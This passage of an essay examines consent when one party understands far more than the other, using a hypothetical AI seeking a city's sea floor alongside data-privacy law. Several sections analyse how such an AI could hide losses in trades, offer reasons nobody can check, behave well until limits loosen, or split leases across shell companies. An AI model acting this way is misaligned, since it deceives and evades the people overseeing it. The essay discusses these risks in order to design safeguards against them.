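Salib and Goldstein add that if the parties value later gains less than earlier ones, it will generally just take more trades for trading to beat attacking. But more trades are not always enough. If each trade is worth only a fraction δ of the one before, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − δ), so trading beats attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. However, Salib and Goldstein expect many billions of trades, which could follow one another so quickly that δ would be very close to 1.

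A more serious difficulty is that voluntary trade reliably benefits both sides only if each can tell what it is giving up. Suppose one trade in 1,000 hides a loss of 5,000 that the human side cannot recognize. The average trade is then worth

0.999 × 3 − 0.001 × 5,000 ≈ −2.

People would get poorer while almost every deal looked good. Even Salib and Goldstein's example has a little of the sea-floor problem, because the people who supply the computing power don't know what the AI will use it for.

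Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The traders in these cases were all human, so the findings may not apply when one party understands far more than the other.

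Their example of cleaner fish is closer to the city's situation. These small fish swim safely into the mouths of much larger predators and eat debris from their teeth. Neither side has to understand the other, because each gets its benefit at once and can come back for more. The city could similarly lease one hectare for a year in return for a year's supply of the drug. It would learn a little from each lease before signing the next.

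The AI might fairly object that its use of the site may require a large investment, and that the city could raise the price every year once the equipment was in place. The AI could reasonably ask for a longer lease or a limit on price increases, but neither would require the city to sign away the sea floor forever.

### Dealing with stronger parties under law

People already make deals with parties far stronger and better informed than they are. Someone who opens a bank account understands very little of what the bank will do with her money, yet she is usually safe. If the law can protect her, perhaps it could also protect a city that makes a deal with an AI.

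The law protects a bank customer mainly because other people understand banks. Regulators employ economists and accountants who are about as capable as the bank's own staff, and rival banks have experts too. Yampolskiy similarly notes in The Great Simplification that nobody has ever found a way to make people entirely trustworthy, but that a group can control one person because everyone has roughly the same power and intelligence.

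Rost examines how legislators oversee central banks. They can see whether a bank is meeting its inflation target, question its leaders with the help of staff economists, and replace those leaders. These checks are fairly independent, so if the bank is secretive, legislators can still demand answers or appoint someone else. But all of the checks rely on the legislators' ability to judge the bank's performance. If the overseers of an AI lose that ability, Rost argues, the checks fail together. For example, if three independent checks each miss one harmful decision in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three, but as many as one in ten could if the checks all depend on the same judgment.

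The residents could judge the AI by its results instead, as people judge a doctor whose methods they don't understand. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to trusting an AI with authority, but warns that the AI may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. If fish stocks fell after the lease began, only the AI might know whether its equipment or a warmer ocean caused the decline.

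Other AIs could restore some balance. Rost suggests that several systems with different objectives might check one another. A rival system with nothing to gain from the lease could examine the plan and warn the city. If the two systems disagreed, the city would have good reason to wait. Their agreement would be less informative, since different models often make the same mistakes. Still, having AIs check one another is probably the best answer to concerns about unequal ability, because the law already relies on experts to check other experts.

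### Guardrails for early deals

Some agreements are possible only while people don't know the outcome. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, from the research organization Forethought, summarizes Forethought's paper *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The paper covers deals between people or countries, in which AI's main role is to settle disputes and enforce the terms.

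The reasoning is the same as for insurance, which a homeowner must buy before lightning strikes. Suppose two countries each have a 50 percent chance of ending up with all the world's resources, and each values a share s at √s. Leaving it to chance is worth 0.5 × √1 = 0.5 to each. Agreeing to split everything equally is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. Once one country knows that it will win, it has no selfish reason to share, so they must agree before either knows who will win.

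Forethought considers two other kinds of deal. Some people could take on more risk about how rich society will become, in return for a higher expected share. Others could bet on moral questions, so that someone who cares especially about worlds where a certain moral view is correct would have more influence in those worlds.

These deals can be fair even though nobody knows what will happen, because neither side knows more than the other. With the lease, however, the AI knows what it wants the sea floor for and the city does not, which gives the AI an unfair advantage in bargaining.

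Forethought worries that, even in deals with each other, people might commit themselves to enormous consequences before they are wise enough to do so. It suggests three safeguards: people must show that they understand the deal, they may stake only a limited fraction of their future resources, and there must be a way to void deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made. Each safeguard is harder to apply when one party is an AI far more capable than the people judging the deal.

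Only the AI knows all the right answers to a test of whether residents understand the deal. If it wrote the test, it could make the questions easy and leave out anything that might lead the city to refuse. Human examiners could still test whether residents know who pays if the AI causes damage, how to cancel, and what the AI has said it cannot explain. A resident who answered correctly would know what protection she has, even if she knew nothing about the AI's purpose.

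A cap is the easiest of the three to enforce, because people can measure hectares and count money. But it limits only how much the city hands over, and the city could still lose far more than that amount suggests. One percent of the sea floor might include the only breeding ground of an important fish, or the only place for something the city will badly want in fifty years and cannot yet imagine. The city can set a cap by itself, but it needs help to know whether the cap is low enough.

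To void a deal as a mistake, a judge has to decide whether it was clearly a mistake when it was made or only turned out badly. A human judge would struggle to assess what the AI knew, and the AI should not rule on its own contract. An independent AI could advise the judge, but she would have little basis for rejecting its advice. The parties would also have to undo the deal. If the AI had traded a cure for the use of a site, it could leave the site, but nobody would want to take the cure back from patients who had recovered.

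It would be simpler to let the lease expire unless the city renews it. Nobody would then have to prove the original deal was a mistake, since a dissatisfied majority of residents could decline to renew it. Expiry would not protect them from damage that was already permanent or that they never noticed.

### What the city would accept if it understood

The AI might tell the residents that they would gladly accept the lease if they understood its purpose. Philosophers call such agreement hypothetical consent. It is attractive here because nobody can obtain informed consent to the actual use.

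The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In one of his examples, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday because he didn't know it was valuable, but on Tuesday he learns what it is worth. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. The hypothetical agreement may be evidence of what is fair or what he wants, but it does not bind him.

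In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), the philosopher David Enoch replies that hypothetical consent can matter even though it is not a kind of consent. He separates two values that people often call autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's own affairs, and non-alienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments. Sovereignty requires actual consent, but what a person would have agreed to can matter for non-alienation. For example, when doctors treat an unconscious patient, it seems important that they choose what she would have wanted.

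Enoch's distinction explains why both sides have a point. If the lease fits the residents' deepest commitments, that is a reason in its favor. But the residents are awake and can answer for themselves, so what they would have said doesn't entitle the AI to ignore a refusal. Their hypothetical answer could at most help them decide whether to agree.

They would also need some reason to believe the AI's prediction. They could test it on easier cases, for instance by asking it to predict how 200 residents will judge a complicated plan for a new port after a month of studying it. If its predictions kept coming true, its claim about the sea floor would deserve some weight. But they could never test it on a plan that no resident can understand.

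When a plan is far beyond people's understanding, there may be no answer to whether they would want it if they understood it. In the last of Conitzer's memoirs, humans set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. It decides that ants would probably want to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. Its members disagree about how to work out what ants would want. Conitzer suspects that the question may be meaningless, because an ant that understood relativity would have to be very different from an ant.

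Likewise, a resident whose mind could grasp the AI's plan might no longer care about the harbor, or might care about things no human has ever valued. Different ways of improving her mind might lead to different answers, and it is not obvious why any of these altered people should speak for her. If the AI picked one of them, it would be substituting its own judgment for hers.

Hypothetical consent is more useful when the gap in understanding is small. If a resident could understand the plan after a year of study, she would still be recognizably the same person afterward. Asking what she would then want is much like asking what a busy patient would say if she had time to read the whole consent form.

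### Dissenters and people not yet born

Suppose the city votes on the lease, and 60 percent of voters are in favor and 40 percent refuse. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, explains why informed consent fits such decisions badly. If every person has a veto, almost no project that affects many people can go ahead. Otherwise, some people have to live with a project they refused, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call this informed consent.

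Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent to the development of advanced AI, given in elections that focus on the risks by voters who are well informed about them. The city's voters can't be well informed about the use of the sea floor, but they can be told the limits of the lease and what the AI has refused or failed to explain.

A vote gives the city authority to act, but not the consent of everyone in it. Cities often lease public land over some residents' objections, and those residents usually have no complaint beyond having lost. They would have a much stronger complaint if the lease put their lives at risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks a passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives whether to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. Even if the passenger agreed eagerly, he could not consent for his relatives.

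So the majority could reasonably give up the city's use of the site, but it should not give up anyone's right to compensation for injury. The residents who wanted the cure could pay into a fund for those who are harmed. People in neighboring towns need the same protection, since currents can carry damage along the coast to them and they had no vote.

Voters who approve each deal separately might also take on more total risk than they would ever have agreed to. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2 percent chance that continued AI development leads to human extinction, and warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. Similarly, if each deal the city signs carries an independent 2 percent risk of ruin, its chance of being ruined passes 50 percent with the 35th deal.

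A perpetual lease mostly affects people who cannot vote on it because they have not been born yet. If the city's population stays at a million and people live 80 years on average, five million people will be born there over the next 400 years. They cannot consent to the lease, and nobody knows them well enough to say what they would want.

Parents make decisions for young children under a duty to look after their interests, and the current residents could act as trustees for future ones in much the same way. Rost describes the legal scholar Evan Fox-Decent's theory of government, which bases authority on this kind of duty. Under this theory, people need not choose their trustee, but the arrangement must be revocable, which rules out a lease that no later generation can end.

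One complication, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that a deal that changes a city enough will also change who meets whom and which children are born. Someone born 200 years later might owe her existence to the lease, so she could not easily say that it had made her worse off. But today's residents would still do wrong if they knowingly left behind a poisoned coast, whoever ended up living on it.

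Refusing the lease also affects people who have no say, because those who would later develop dementia would lose the cure. But a refusal is usually easier to reverse than an acceptance. The AI might repeat its offer, or someone else might find a cure without asking for the sea floor. Renewable 25-year leases would let the city have the cure now and give each generation a chance to decide. If the AI will accept only a perpetual lease, the residents must choose between curing their own patients and protecting the freedom of future residents. In that case, the AI should at least be able to tell them why 25 years is not enough.

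## Rules that protect people who do not understand

The city can set conditions for its lease, but the woman with the weather app can only accept or refuse the company's terms. If she can't protect herself by understanding the terms, legislators could decide for her what the company may do with her data. But the law would then forbid deals that some people want. Solove (2012), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, called this the consent dilemma. Consent to the use of personal data often means very little, but paternalistic regulation, the most obvious remedy, denies people a choice even more directly.

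In his later article on murky consent, Solove notes that regulation could stop people from trading their data for discounts, which some do gladly, or from using location tracking that they find useful. If the law ignored every consent that rested on poor information, hardly anyone could make a valid decision about data. Regulators would then have to write rules for countless uses that keep changing, and Solove doubts they could.

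He also thinks stricter consent requirements can backfire. A company may be cautious with data if its users merely failed to opt out, because it knows that its permission is doubtful. If it has a million recorded clicks on "accept", it may feel entitled to do more with the data, even though most of those users only wanted to get rid of a banner.

### Murky consent and its four duties

Under murky consent, users could still agree with a tap, but the company's weak license would come with four duties:

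- It must obtain consent in a way that suits the risk. A posted notice may do for a trivial use, but a dangerous one calls for a warning that slows the user down. Trickery is never acceptable.
- It must not use data in ways that people would not reasonably expect.
- It must be loyal, which means putting users' interests before its own.
- It must not expose users or society to unreasonable risk, given the benefits.

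Suppose a photo-sharing site wants to sell its users' old family pictures to a company training an image generator. When the users signed up in 2010, they accepted a term that let the site share data with third parties.

Accepting a vague term was weak consent for a use this risky, because nobody can easily remove a child's picture from a trained model. The site could get stronger consent by asking again with a prominent warning. Reasonable expectations are a bigger obstacle, since nobody who uploaded pictures in 2010 expected them to be used to train AI. Solove says a company can't solve this problem by adding a sentence about AI training to its privacy notice, even if users click to accept. The sale also looks disloyal, because the site takes the money and its users get nothing. Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on facts such as how often the generator reproduces a recognizable child.

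The site could instead use the same pictures to train a search tool that helps each user find photos of her dog. Users would probably expect such a tool and would benefit from it, and the pictures would never leave the site. Murky consent would probably permit the search tool and forbid the sale, while a broad clause about "improving our services" might permit both.

Loyalty is the hardest of these duties to apply. Taken literally, it would stop a free weather app from selling any data that its users would rather keep private, even if the sales pay for the forecasts. Solove wants the law to treat companies as fiduciaries, like doctors. Doctors may charge for their work, so the duty can't rule out all profit, but someone has to decide how much is too much.

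Companies will complain that they can't know in advance what is lawful. Solove considers this uncertainty a virtue, because a company that feels it is "walking a minefield" will be careful. This argument is persuasive for the sale of children's pictures, but less so for a small developer who can't afford a lawyer and drops a harmless feature. A regulator could help by publishing a short list of uses that are always acceptable.

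Solove wants the law to ask what people would agree to if they could consent meaningfully. Such hypothetical consent is a poor reason to let an AI take a city's sea floor. Solove's use of it is easier to defend because the user has already clicked "agree", and hypothetical consent can only limit what that click permits the company to do.

### Giving up mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider want lawmakers to stop forcing companies to disclose their terms. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), they argue that disclosure has failed in every area where lawmakers have tried it, and that better drafting can't fix it. One reason is that disclosures accumulate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, designed a mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests. But a borrower who signs a mortgage receives at least 50 forms, which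 can easily run to more than a hundred pages, or over three hours of reading at two minutes a page.

Lawmakers created each disclosure form to solve one problem, and no single agency can reduce the total number of forms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare people's attention to a common pasture that lawmakers have overgrazed. They argue that disclosure doesn't necessarily need a replacement, because abandoning a rule that doesn't work loses nothing.

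This goes too far. A reviewer in The Regulatory Review objected that they ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. They also claim that intermediaries can digest complicated information and advise other people without any disclosure rules. A restaurant critic can, by tasting the food, but an AI reader cannot find out that a weather app sells location records unless the company publishes the fact. Few companies posted privacy notices in 1998, when doing so was voluntary.

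Ben-Shahar and Schneider are more convincing when they say that policymakers sometimes have to decide which problems need real regulation. The legal scholar James Nehf makes a similar point in an abstract published on the blog of Public Citizen, a consumer group. He argues that notice-and-consent lets policymakers avoid discussing which commercial practices to permit and which to ban. If the photo site's privacy notice were abolished, a legislature or regulator would still have to decide whether the site may sell the pictures.

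### Easy agreement and later review

American courts mostly let companies bind customers to terms easily, then review those terms if somebody sues. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarized this practice in its *Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, which its members approved in 2022. The *Restatement* concedes that for most consumers, studying the terms is "neither rational nor feasible".

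According to The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's website, standard terms become part of a contract if the business gives reasonable notice of them and a meaningful opportunity to review them and to avoid the deal. Even after a term becomes part of the contract, courts can refuse to enforce it if it unreasonably favors the business and unfairly surprises the consumer. Other rules cover terms that contradict what the seller promised or give the business unrestricted discretion over its own obligations. Courts interpret unclear terms against the business that wrote them.

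This is close to Llewellyn's blanket assent. The photo site's clause would probably become part of the contract, but a user could argue that AI training was an unfair surprise, or that "third parties" did not clearly include AI companies. It is hard to say whether she would win.

Courts sometimes find that a customer never agreed to the terms. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a fitness customer to an arbitration clause in the company's terms of use. One screen told users that they agreed to the terms by signing up, but the button on it said "Continue". The ruling helped her, but a company can avoid the problem by relabeling the button, which won't help customers understand the terms.

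Courts have also started to apply the Restatement's rule on changed terms. Garmisa (2023) describes how an Arizona credit union posted a notice with customers' electronic statements adding an arbitration clause to their accounts. Eva Cornell, a customer, never responded. The Arizona Supreme Court adopted the rule from a draft of the Restatement, under which silence can count as acceptance if the customer had reasonable notice and a reasonable chance to reject the change and keep the old terms. That second condition means the weather app's company could not simply post a policy in June that permits location sales and treat the user's next look at the forecast as agreement.

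The Restatement has critics on both sides. ATRA, a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, complains in *Controversial Restatement Adopted by American Law Institute* (2022) that the Restatement creates a new theory of "deceptive contracts" and may encourage judges to strike down arbitration agreements. Dee Pridgen, a legal scholar who advised on the project, asked in the title of a post whether the draft was perpetuating a legal fiction.

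A bigger problem is that hardly anyone sues over a small loss. Suppose an unfair clause costs each of a million customers $5. If 100 of them sue and recover $1,000 each, the company pays $100,000 and keeps $4.9 million. A ban on class actions reduces the company's risk further.

The EU handles this better. Under a 1993 directive, a term that the consumer did not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to her detriment (Rieländer 2025, *Policing Consumer Contract Terms under US and EU Law*). Organizations with a legitimate interest in protecting consumers can go to court to stop a company from using such a term, without waiting for a consumer to notice a $5 loss.

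Judges still have to decide what is unfair, and the EU's top court has given them little guidance. It has occasionally asked whether a fair-dealing business could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term if they had negotiated it individually. Rieländer doubts that judges can answer this. He adds that consumers who don't know their legal rights might agree to a very bad term even if they did negotiate.

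### Letting an informed group decide

A small group of users could learn enough to make the decision for everyone. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose consent assemblies, modeled on the citizens' assemblies that discussed same-sex marriage and abortion in Ireland. An assembly would work roughly like this:

1. A regulator or company submits a written request that describes the use of data, the reasons for it and its possible effects.
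2. The organizers, perhaps a data protection authority, invite people at random and choose members by lottery from those who accept. They balance the group by demographics and perhaps by attitudes to privacy. Existing assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and end up with 30 to 200 members.
3. Members hear from the companies and from independent experts, and can question them.
4. They discuss one purpose at a time, such as advertising measurement, because a separate assembly for every company would be impractical.
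5. If at least 75 percent agree, they recommend accepting the use, accepting it with conditions, or rejecting it.
6. A new group reconsiders the decision when the technology or the law changes.

Kyi and colleagues imagine an assembly considering a plan almost identical to the photo site's. Its members include people who never used the platforms, since they may appear in other people's pictures, and it refuses consent. In their other example, an assembly lets websites collect data to improve their design but not to run advertising experiments or build addictive interfaces. The researchers invented both decisions, so these examples don't show what real members would decide.

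An assembly would take far less time than having everyone read the terms. A large one might have 100 members who meet for 20 days, or 16,000 hours in total at eight hours a day. If 50 million people each spent ten minutes reading a single privacy policy, they would spend 8.3 million hours, about 500 times as much, and would understand far less than the assembly's members.

The 75 percent rule needs a limit on how often a company may ask. If 70 percent of the public would accept a practice after careful study, about 16 percent of 100-member assemblies would still, by chance, contain at least 75 supporters. A company that could put the same request to five assemblies would have a 59 percent chance of getting a yes from at least one. Under the proposal, a refused company must submit an updated request before another assembly meets, but the changes might be very small.

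A hundred strangers cannot consent for the woman with the weather app, just as a majority of the city's voters cannot consent for the rest. It seems best to treat an assembly's decision as a default that individuals may refuse. If fewer than 75 percent of an assembly's members approve, the company should probably not get permission.

The table compares the four approaches, using the sale of the old photographs as the example.

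| Approach | What the individual has to do | What the enforcer has to do | Could the site sell the photographs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murky consent | Pay attention to serious warnings | Judge expectations, loyalty and risk, case by case | Almost certainly not |
| No mandated disclosure | Rely on reputation and advisers | Decide which practices need regulation | Depends on other laws |
| Restatement | Notice the harm and sue | Judge particular terms after a dispute | Uncertain |
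| Consent assembly | Nothing, unless the lottery picks her | Run the assembly and make companies follow its decision | No, in the researchers' example |

### Cooling off, leaving and limiting the loss

Some older consumer protections require much less judgment from anyone. A cooling-off period lets a buyer cancel without giving a reason. An FTC rule gives Americans three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. EU law gives people 14 days to cancel most online purchases, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide an online function for doing so.

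Cooling-off periods work well against sales pressure and faults that show up quickly. They are less useful for data, because a customer is unlikely to learn within 14 days that an insurer has bought her location records. A better rule would also bar the company from selling any records during those 14 days, so that she could change her mind before any were sold.

Exit rights let people leave an agreement long after they accepted it. Solove calls the right to revoke consent a backstop because it gives people a way out even if their original consent was doubtful. But companies can make leaving difficult. The FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule would have required them to make canceling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required analysis of costs and alternatives. The FTC can still bring cases under an older law,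 and in September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

Users who leave a service cannot get back data the company has already sold, which is a reason to limit how much data the company can build up. The US law on video rental records lets people agree in advance to the sharing of their viewing history, but only for up to two years at a time. An app that records a user's location every five minutes collects about 105,000 records a year. If the company had to delete each record after 30 days, it would never hold more than 8,640 per user. An inspector could check this by looking at the date on the oldest record, without knowing what buyers might infer from the data.

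These limits will block some deals that people wanted. A runner may want her fitness app to keep ten years of routes, so the law should let her extend the limit for her own use, but not so that the data can be sold to others. Other people would lose a discount, perhaps a small one, because browsing records sold cheaply in 2007. The loss would be greater if the company had to start charging for a free service or shut it down.

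### Asking people less often

The EU is reconsidering when companies have to ask for consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposal would mean that websites show fewer cookie banners and people can save their preferences in their browsers.

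The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its own version on October 21, 2026. Under this version, cookies would need no consent for six purposes, including measuring ads chosen only to match the page (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). A site would have to wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again. But the Council removed the rule that would have made websites obey a signal from the browser. None of this is law yet, because Parliament still has to adopt a position and then negotiate with the Council. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

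Exempting low-risk cookies seems sensible, because it leaves people more attention for decisions that matter. Dropping the browser signal is harder to defend. Under the four-month rule, someone who regularly visits 105 sites and refuses every request could have to refuse 315 times a year, whereas a signal that every site had to obey would let her refuse once. Max Schrems, founder of the European privacy group noyb, says the tracking industry is terrified of people being able to "simply say 'no'".

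The Council would also write into the GDPR that companies may develop and run AI using personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking users for consent. Cornelißen points out that AI providers often rely on this ground already, though the legality of doing so has been disputed. The photo site or the AI company would still have to show that its interest outweighed the users' interests.

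Defenders of consent can argue that when companies stop asking, even badly informed users lose a chance to refuse. This is a serious point, because a refusal counts even when it is uninformed. The GDPR already lets people object to uses of their data based on legitimate interest, although a company can continue if it has compelling grounds. But objecting does little good after a model has been trained. A company should therefore have to announce its plans, wait a few months before training, and leave out the data of anyone who objects. This would give people a chance to refuse without treating their silence as permission.

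### When the other party understands more than the regulator

Most of these rules depend on a judge or official understanding the deal better than the consumer does. If a highly capable AI tries to acquire a city's sea floor for a purpose no human can understand, the regulator understands the deal no better than anyone else.

Solove's duties would then be very hard to enforce. Residents can't form reasonable expectations about a use they can't imagine. To judge loyalty, a regulator would have to know why the AI chose this site and whether a different plan would have served the city better. The AI could give her excellent-sounding reasons that she had no way to check. A judge applying the Restatement would have the same trouble deciding whether a term unreasonably favored the AI. A consent assembly could spend 20 days with the best teachers available and still learn only what the AI was able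 to explain.

Limits on size and duration, like the cap in Forethought's guardrails, are much easier to enforce because an inspector can measure the site and check the dates without understanding the AI's reasoning. The table shows how some simple limits would work and what they could miss.

| Limit | How an inspector checks it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may use one hectare | Survey the site | Effects outside the site, or many small leases |
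| The lease ends after a year | Check that the AI has left | Permanent damage during the year |
| The AI must restore a small test plot before it can use more | Compare the plot with its earlier condition | Effects that take decades to appear |
| The AI pays a deposit, which the city keeps if fish catches fall by 20 percent | Read the catch records | Harm to anything nobody is counting |

The size limit has to apply to all of the AI's deals combined. A thousand one-hectare leases, each signed by a different company that the AI controls, would give it the whole ten square kilometers.

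With a deposit, nobody has to prove what killed the fish, because the city keeps the money if catches fall far enough, whatever the cause. But if catches fall that far naturally in one year out of 20, a $2 billion deposit costs the AI an average of $100 million a year for declines it didn't cause, so it will want something in return.

None of these limits helps much if the city can't enforce it. Before signing, the city should make sure it keeps control of something the AI needs, such as the only power cable to the site.

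Simple limits would rule out some large, permanent projects that were safe. The city could relax them gradually, from one hectare to ten and then to a hundred. But a capable AI might behave well until the limits became loose enough to be useful to it, so a good record does not prove that the next step is safe. At each step, the city should allow only as much as it could bear to lose.

Duties that require judging someone's reasons would still be useful against the people who run the AI. Even if a judge cannot follow the AI's plan for the sea floor, she can understand an email in which an executive admits that the project will poison the harbor.
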